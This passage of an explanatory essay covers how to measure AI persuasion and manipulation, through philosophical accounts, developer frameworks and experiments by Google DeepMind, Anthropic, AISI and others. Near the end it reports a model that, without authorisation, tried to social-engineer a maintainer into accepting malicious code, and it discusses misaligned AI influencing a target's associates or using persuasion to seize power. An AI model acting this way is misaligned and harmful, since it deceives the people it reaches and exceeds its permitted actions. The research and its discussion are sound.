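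On Klenk's account, we can't tell from the text alone whether the brief or the leaflet is manipulative. The brief is manipulative if the campaigners cut the repair because test readers found the longer version less convincing, but it's an honest error if they cut it because they mistakenly thought the engineer had withdrawn the estimate. Similarly, they might describe the school bus to show parents who is in danger, or only because frightened parents are more likely to vote.

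The theory suits AI because it doesn't require the system to have intentions, and we can ask instead what a method of influence is for. The reward model in the 2025 political experiments picked replies for their predicted effect on opinion rather than for how well they revealed reasons. That seems to meet Klenk's definition of manipulation even when the chosen reply was an accurate list of facts. But if a manipulative reply can leave a listener better informed, it is less clear how the manipulation has harmed her.

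Klenk suggests a test that an evaluator could adapt. The evaluator would ask a model to persuade the councillor, then ask the same model to help her see the reasons that bear on her decision, and compare the answers. If only the second answer mentions the repair, its omission from the first is a sign of indifference. The evaluator could then detect the one-sided brief without guessing at motives, provided the model knows about the repair.

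Klenk admits that all generative AI might count as manipulative under his definition, in which case the definition wouldn't help separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. He also leaves open exactly what it takes to reveal reasons. If it requires giving every relevant reason, no short message could do it.

### Can good reasons put pressure on someone?

McKenna argues that even rational persuasion can threaten a person's autonomy. In an example he takes from the philosopher George Tsai, Peter wants his daughter Claire to go to law school instead of studying philosophy, and bombards her with arguments. Even if the arguments are good and Claire is rational to accept them, hearing them from her father while she is still deciding puts pressure on her beyond the force of the arguments, and she loses the chance to think the choice through for herself.

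In McKenna's own example, a doctor presses a patient, Craig, to use a medical device, and also controls which treatments Craig can have. The doctor doesn't have the condition himself and can say little about the device's cost or inconvenience, so Craig is getting one-sided information as well as being pressured. Either could explain why the conversation seems wrong, so Claire's case is better evidence that good arguments can be a problem even when no relevant information is missing.

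Philosophers also discuss whether rational persuasion is paternalistic. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that if it is, it is paternalistic in that it interferes with people's inquiries to improve their own knowledge or understanding.

A persuasion experiment with a single short conversation would mostly miss such pressure, since the participant has no relationship with the chatbot and can forget it afterwards. The concern seems more relevant to a chatbot someone consults every day. McKenna suggests that people who work through a wide range of reasons gain understanding, even if people who don't are just as rational. An evaluator could ask people to explain the case for and against their new opinion in their own words. Someone who could only repeat the chatbot's conclusion would have gained less understanding than someone who could say what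 might change their mind.

### Good arguments from a few suppliers

Good reasons can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child may fall ill even though nobody was manipulated. Even people who think the method of persuasion matters therefore have reason to look at outcomes too.

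McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, is more concerned with power. He considers AI that gives genuine arguments for conclusions its owners sincerely hold, setting aside lies and malicious users. A society's debates draw on the arguments in circulation, which he calls the "marketplace of arguments". People need time to write and spread arguments, while an AI model can produce them in huge numbers. Only a few companies can build the leading models, so those companies could come to decide which arguments most people encounter.

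Suppose the two sides of the bridge debate each publish 50 different messages, all true and well argued, and a resident reads ten at random. She will almost certainly see both sides. If the campaign for closure uses AI to write 950 more messages of the same quality, the chance that all ten support closure rises to about 61%. She will have read nothing false or badly reasoned, but she probably won't have seen any of the other side's arguments.

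On this view, one copy of the brief or the leaflet hardly matters. If closure is the right decision, the brief may do no harm and the leaflet may protect children. But McKenna's worry would apply if one company wrote the messages about every bridge in the country, even if every bridge were unsafe.

McKenna doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people. AI has since beaten elite debaters in the 2026 experiments, but its lead disappeared when researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, which fits McKenna's view that the main danger is quantity. Stafford would reply that the other side will be persuading people too. The philosopher Christian Tarsney doubts that the two sides' efforts will reliably balance. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), he points out that one party could gain a large advantage in an election just by getting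 a new model a few months before its rivals.

An evaluator concerned with outcomes would consider how large the persuasive effect is, how many people the model reaches, who controls it, and whether its audience also hears opposing arguments. A laboratory experiment can measure only the first. People also disagree about which outcomes are harmful. McKenna imagines health officials using AI to promote a new vaccine. People who trust the vaccine would count each vaccination as a success, while those who don't would see the campaign as a dangerous use of AI.

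### What would she think if she knew more?

Tarsney's standard compares what people believe after hearing from an AI with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they had seen all the publicly available information on the question and had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from what they would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

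Suppose the councillor thinks there is a 40% chance that closure is the town's best option. If she had read the engineer's report, seen the ambulance times and repair costs, and had a week to think, she would say 60%. If the brief moves her to 90%, it is deceptive, even though every sentence in it is true, because she ends up 30 points from her informed view after starting 20 points away. If the leaflet moves her to 65%, it is not deceptive, because she ends up 5 points away.

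The standard doesn't catch every one-sided argument. If the brief had moved the councillor to 70%, it would not count as deceptive, because it would have brought her closer to her informed view, even though she still wouldn't know about the repair. A guilt trip would also pass if it led her to a vote she would endorse on reflection. El-Sayed and colleagues could still object to how the guilt trip worked.

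Tarsney judges an AI's honesty by the person's own informed view so that developers and officials don't have to decide what everyone ought to believe. If the test were only whether people ended up with true beliefs, an AI could hide a vaccine's side effects to make people trust the vaccine and still count as honest, as long as the vaccine was safe. He doesn't assume that people would reason perfectly, because he wants conditions that researchers could roughly create.

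To apply the standard directly, researchers would record people's beliefs or choices before they heard from the AI, after they heard from it, and after they studied the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, while developers can produce new versions cheaply. He proposes automated "defensive systems" that add missing context to what other AI systems write. Such a system could add a note to the campaign's brief mentioning the repair. Whoever trained the system would influence what millions of people read, and Tarsney would want strong assurances of political neutrality before any government made such notes compulsory.

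The informed view may also depend on how researchers present the information. A councillor who reads about the rusted girders first might reach a different conclusion from one who reads about the ambulance delay first, even if both read everything. Researchers could vary the order and see how much the answers change. If the answers changed a lot, there would be no single informed view to measure the AI against.

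### When the rankings disagree

The table gives invented results for two AI models. Before talking to a model, people were 20 points from the view they would hold if fully informed. Researchers told each model to argue for that view in half of its conversations and against it in the other half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 2% | 25% |
| Effect when arguing for the informed view, in points | 12 | 14 |
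| Effect when arguing against it, in points | 12 | 2 |
| Average distance from the informed view afterwards, in points | 20 | 14 |
| Number of users | 10,000 | 5 million |

Model A writes calm, selective briefs, and model B writes emotional messages that leave out nothing important. An evaluator who counts manipulative cues would rank B as more dangerous. One who uses Tarsney's standard would rank A as more dangerous, because it moves people as far from their informed views as towards them. So would one who looks only at the average persuasive effect, which is 12 points for A and 8 for B. But an evaluator worried about concentrated power might choose B, because a single company would be influencing 5 million people.

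Some of these disagreements come from crude measurement. If B's emotional messages describe real dangers without exaggerating them, an evaluator who cares about method should probably not count them as manipulative, and would then have less reason to prefer A. Better measurement wouldn't settle whether B's reach is a problem, because that depends on how much influence one company should have.

Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal of winning people over, then tested it with and without an instruction to use manipulative techniques. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative cue when it had the instruction, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them.

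People were less likely to move towards the model's position when their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model disparaged other groups. The researchers didn't assign these individual cues at random, so this doesn't show that fear backfires. The model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

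## How do developers and regulators evaluate persuasion risk?

Developers and regulators disagree about whether to measure persuasion and what to measure. OpenAI stopped grading its models' persuasiveness in April 2025, while Google DeepMind published results on harmful manipulation for a new model that November. European rules depend mostly on whether people are harmed.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

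OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. In the first version, OpenAI graded each model's risk from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion when the company changed the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

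Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could create new risks of severe harm, and persuasion isn't one of them. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by setting out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, limiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigating misuse.

These measures may stop a model from writing propaganda, or catch a customer who gets it to do so, but they don't show how persuasive the model is. OpenAI's framework no longer calls for a persuasion score of any kind, whether for effect, method, accuracy or willingness.

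Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators, or one for its existing usage rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's term for areas where it is still developing tests. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best parts of the first version, and he pointed out that other companies' frameworks lacked it.

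In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reasons were a break-in by one of the company's models during testing and the hacking ability of another, called Astra. Persuasion wasn't among them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still applied the framework the company had described in April 2025.

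### Harm under European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when these practices cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company that exploited shoppers' anxieties to sell them a slightly worse toothpaste might therefore not be covered.

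Developers can also sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps them comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to assess four systemic risks. One is harmful manipulation, which includes influence over large populations and important decision-makers. Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk, so the Code has no maximum persuasion score for all models.

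A rule based on harm is hard to test before a model's release, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to see whether a model can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind use small losses as a stand-in. They also count manipulative methods, whether or not these succeed.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The threshold for this risk covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The definition includes no percentage-point cutoff for a substantial change.

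Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind the company's published results for Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Everyone rated their opinion or preference from 0 to 100. About a third then read slanted information cards as the control group, and the others exchanged at least five messages with the model.

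Half of the people who talked to the model got a version instructed to manipulate them. The researchers told the other version, which had the same hidden goals, not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, people could act on their final opinion, first by making a commitment and then by giving up or risking money.

| Domain | Commitment | Money | Where the model did better than the cards |
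|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Donate a bonus to a campaign group | Beliefs and petitions |
| Investment | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest a bonus in the chosen funds | Beliefs and investments |
| Health | Ask to see a health adviser | Swap a bonus for a trial of a food supplement | Reversing a preference, but only with instructions to manipulate |

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they did not invest anyone's bonus, as participants learned at the end. But participants believed they were giving up money when they chose, so their choices are more informative than another opinion rating would be.

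Results in one domain were poor predictors of results in the others. In health, the model without manipulative instructions was even worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. This may be partly because the health cards resembled reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. The model's safeguards on health topics may also have made it duller to talk to.

Results also varied by country on all twelve outcomes, two for belief and two for action in each of three domains. Participants in India were more likely than others to commit themselves and give up money on health and policy, but less likely to become surer of their views. A test that measured only beliefs, or was run only in Britain or America, would have missed this.

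The researchers report effects as *odds ratios*, which readers can't compare directly with percentage points. The odds of signing a petition are the share of people who sign divided by the share who don't. If half the control group signs, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 2 raises the share to 67%, or 17 extra signatures per hundred people. If only 2% of the control group signs, the same ratio raises the share to about 4%, or about 2 extra signatures per hundred people.

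### Did more manipulation mean more influence?

Akbulut and colleagues call the effect on people *efficacy* and how often a model uses manipulative methods *propensity*. They conclude that neither is a reliable proxy for the other, because in the policy conversations manipulative instructions raised propensity without significantly changing efficacy.

Manipulation may have worked in the other two domains. When given manipulative instructions, the model strengthened more people's existing views about the funds and reversed more people's preferences about the supplements. But the researchers counted manipulative methods only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the AI judge's accuracy only on that subject. They therefore can't tell whether the model used more of these methods in the other two domains, or whether the methods caused these changes.

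The evidence on individual methods is weaker still. The researchers tested many correlations between methods and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the significant correlations may be due to chance. They also found manipulative methods more often in conversations with simulated people than in those with real people. A developer that relies on simulations could therefore overestimate how often its model manipulates users.

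Measuring efficacy and propensity separately doesn't distinguish persuasiveness from reasoning quality. The researchers use the term "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Neither measure shows whether the model's claims were true or whether it left out something important. Propensity captures part of willingness, since it measures how often the model manipulates people without being told to, but it isn't a refusal rate.

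### What Anthropic and the UK government have measured

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had people and its own models write arguments of about 250 words on 28 policy topics, such as rules for AI companions. Readers rated their support from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, were about as persuasive as those by people without special training.

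The researchers used four prompts. The first asked for a compelling case, the second for an expert's mix of rhetorical techniques, and the third for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources, and it was the most persuasive overall. But each model's main score was an average across all four prompts, so a model that moved readers by 0.6 points with logic and 0.2 with invention would score the same as one that did the reverse, if they did equally well with the other two prompts.

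The study measured persuasive effect but not accuracy or willingness. Its control was also weak because it used arguments against undeniable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Readers barely changed their answers to these, but that doesn't show how much their opinions on AI companions would have changed if they had answered the question twice without reading an argument.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a much larger programme. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of studies of beliefs and behaviour, conducted over two years with more than 80,000 participants. AISI researchers also worked on the 2025 political experiments, which measured the accuracy of the models' claims as well as their persuasive effect. Of the work described here, those experiments come closest to measuring persuasion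 and the quality of its content together.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

In all these experiments, participants are sure to encounter the persuader's arguments, which isn't guaranteed in everyday life. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income. They also estimated how people would vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. A single open conversation moved 21 in every 100 people to the chatbot's side, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved about 1. The covert effect could be zero, since its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

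The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. The researchers had tried to create more opportunities by picking a topic related to jobs and money, paying people to have at least ten conversations a week, and eventually adding economic news and suggested questions to the platform.

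Rarity explains only part of the gap, however. Assigning people to the covert chatbot raised the share who heard its case at least once by 51 percentage points. If it influenced only those people, its average effect on them was about

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

The open conversation's effect of 0.36 was still more than five times as large, so lack of exposure accounts for a factor of about two in a roughly tenfold difference. The rest probably reflects how brief the covert arguments were and how much their effect had faded by the final survey. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to make its case heard it more than twice as often as others, but were no more persuaded.

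A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but people rated even the restrained version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, and such training made models more persuasive in the 2025 political experiments.

### Is attention the real limit?

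Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar case with examples from the 2026 US midterm elections. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

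At that response rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. If the chatbot persuaded 21% of those who replied, as the open conversations did in the laboratory, the campaign would gain 357 votes, or about 0.36 percentage points among everyone it texted. That could decide a very close race, but it is far less than a reader would expect from the laboratory figure alone.

Tadepalli's other evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by around four points in key races. But an AI-generated advertisement is different from a conversation with an AI, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five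 operations gained much of an audience. But investigators can only report the operations they find, and the more successful ones may be better hidden.

AI persuasion can also be cost-effective even though people's attention is limited. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

People may also ask chatbots for political advice. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations in a week, 0.01% would be 10,000 requests, all from people already paying attention to the chatbot. Figures like these measure how often chatbots have an opportunity to persuade people,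 which no persuasion score includes.

### Persuasion that needs only one listener

Even if the general public ignores a model's messages, the model can still reach people whose job is to read what strangers send. AISI reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering (manipulating people to get around security) without authorisation. It tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Maintainers routinely review code from outsiders, so the model didn't need a large audience.

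Small chances of success can be enough in such cases. Suppose an AI model has a 2% chance of persuading any one maintainer to accept harmful code, and approaches 50 maintainers independently. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A model that fails in 49 of every 50 attempts to persuade someone would be a poor persuader for a political campaign, but one success might be all an attacker needs. An evaluator who looked only at the average might miss that risk.

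A persuader could also work on the people around its target, which a test based on a single conversation would miss. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that influences someone's allies and most of the information that person sees. To change a councillor's mind about the bridge, such a system might persuade her colleagues and her local newspaper without ever speaking to her.

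In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch agrees that today's models probably don't out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but thinks persuasion is much harder to measure than skill in mathematics or cybersecurity. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and that this ability would matter in many of the earliest ways AI might seize power from people.

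Linch's argument is partly a forecast, and neither Velez and colleagues' results nor the laboratory results settle it. Velez and colleagues tested a restrained chatbot on ordinary users. In the laboratory, moving paid volunteers by 10 points on a policy they have barely thought about is very different from persuading an official to break a security rule. To judge that risk, researchers would need to test trained staff in realistic settings, arranged beforehand so that breaking the rule does no harm.

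### What a report on a model should show

Suppose a developer reports that two versions of the bridge campaign's AI model each move residents by 8 points. To distinguish persuasive ability from reasoning quality, readers would need to know how often each version tried to persuade, how far it moved residents when it tried, and how far it moved them when it had to argue honestly and completely. Here is an invented example, with effects in percentage points.

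| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, counting refusals as zero | 8 | 8 |
| Share of requests it attempts | 80% | 80% |
| Effect when it attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Effect when it attempts but may not say anything false | 9 | 8 |
| Effect when it must also mention the repair and the ambulance delay | 8 | 2 |

The first three rows can't distinguish the two versions, and the fourth barely does, because version B relies more on omission than on lies. The last row shows that version A still persuades people who know the main objections, while version B loses most of its effect on them.

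The developer should report the share of attempts again for each new instruction, since requiring the model to be truthful can lower it. Both versions should also argue for true and false conclusions on questions with known answers. Judges should score the transcripts for accuracy, support and omissions, using the engineer's report and without knowing which conversations changed people's minds. Without those scores, the developer can't rule out that version A is only better at talking residents out of the objections it has to mention.

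Readers also need to know whether the developer tested the released model or one with fewer safeguards. The developer should report results separately for each subject and country, because they varied so much in Google DeepMind's experiments. For readers to judge the risk of mass influence, the developer would also have to report how often the model discusses these subjects in ordinary use. If the worry is instead that the model could talk an engineer into declaring an unsafe bridge safe, the developer should test it on engineers.
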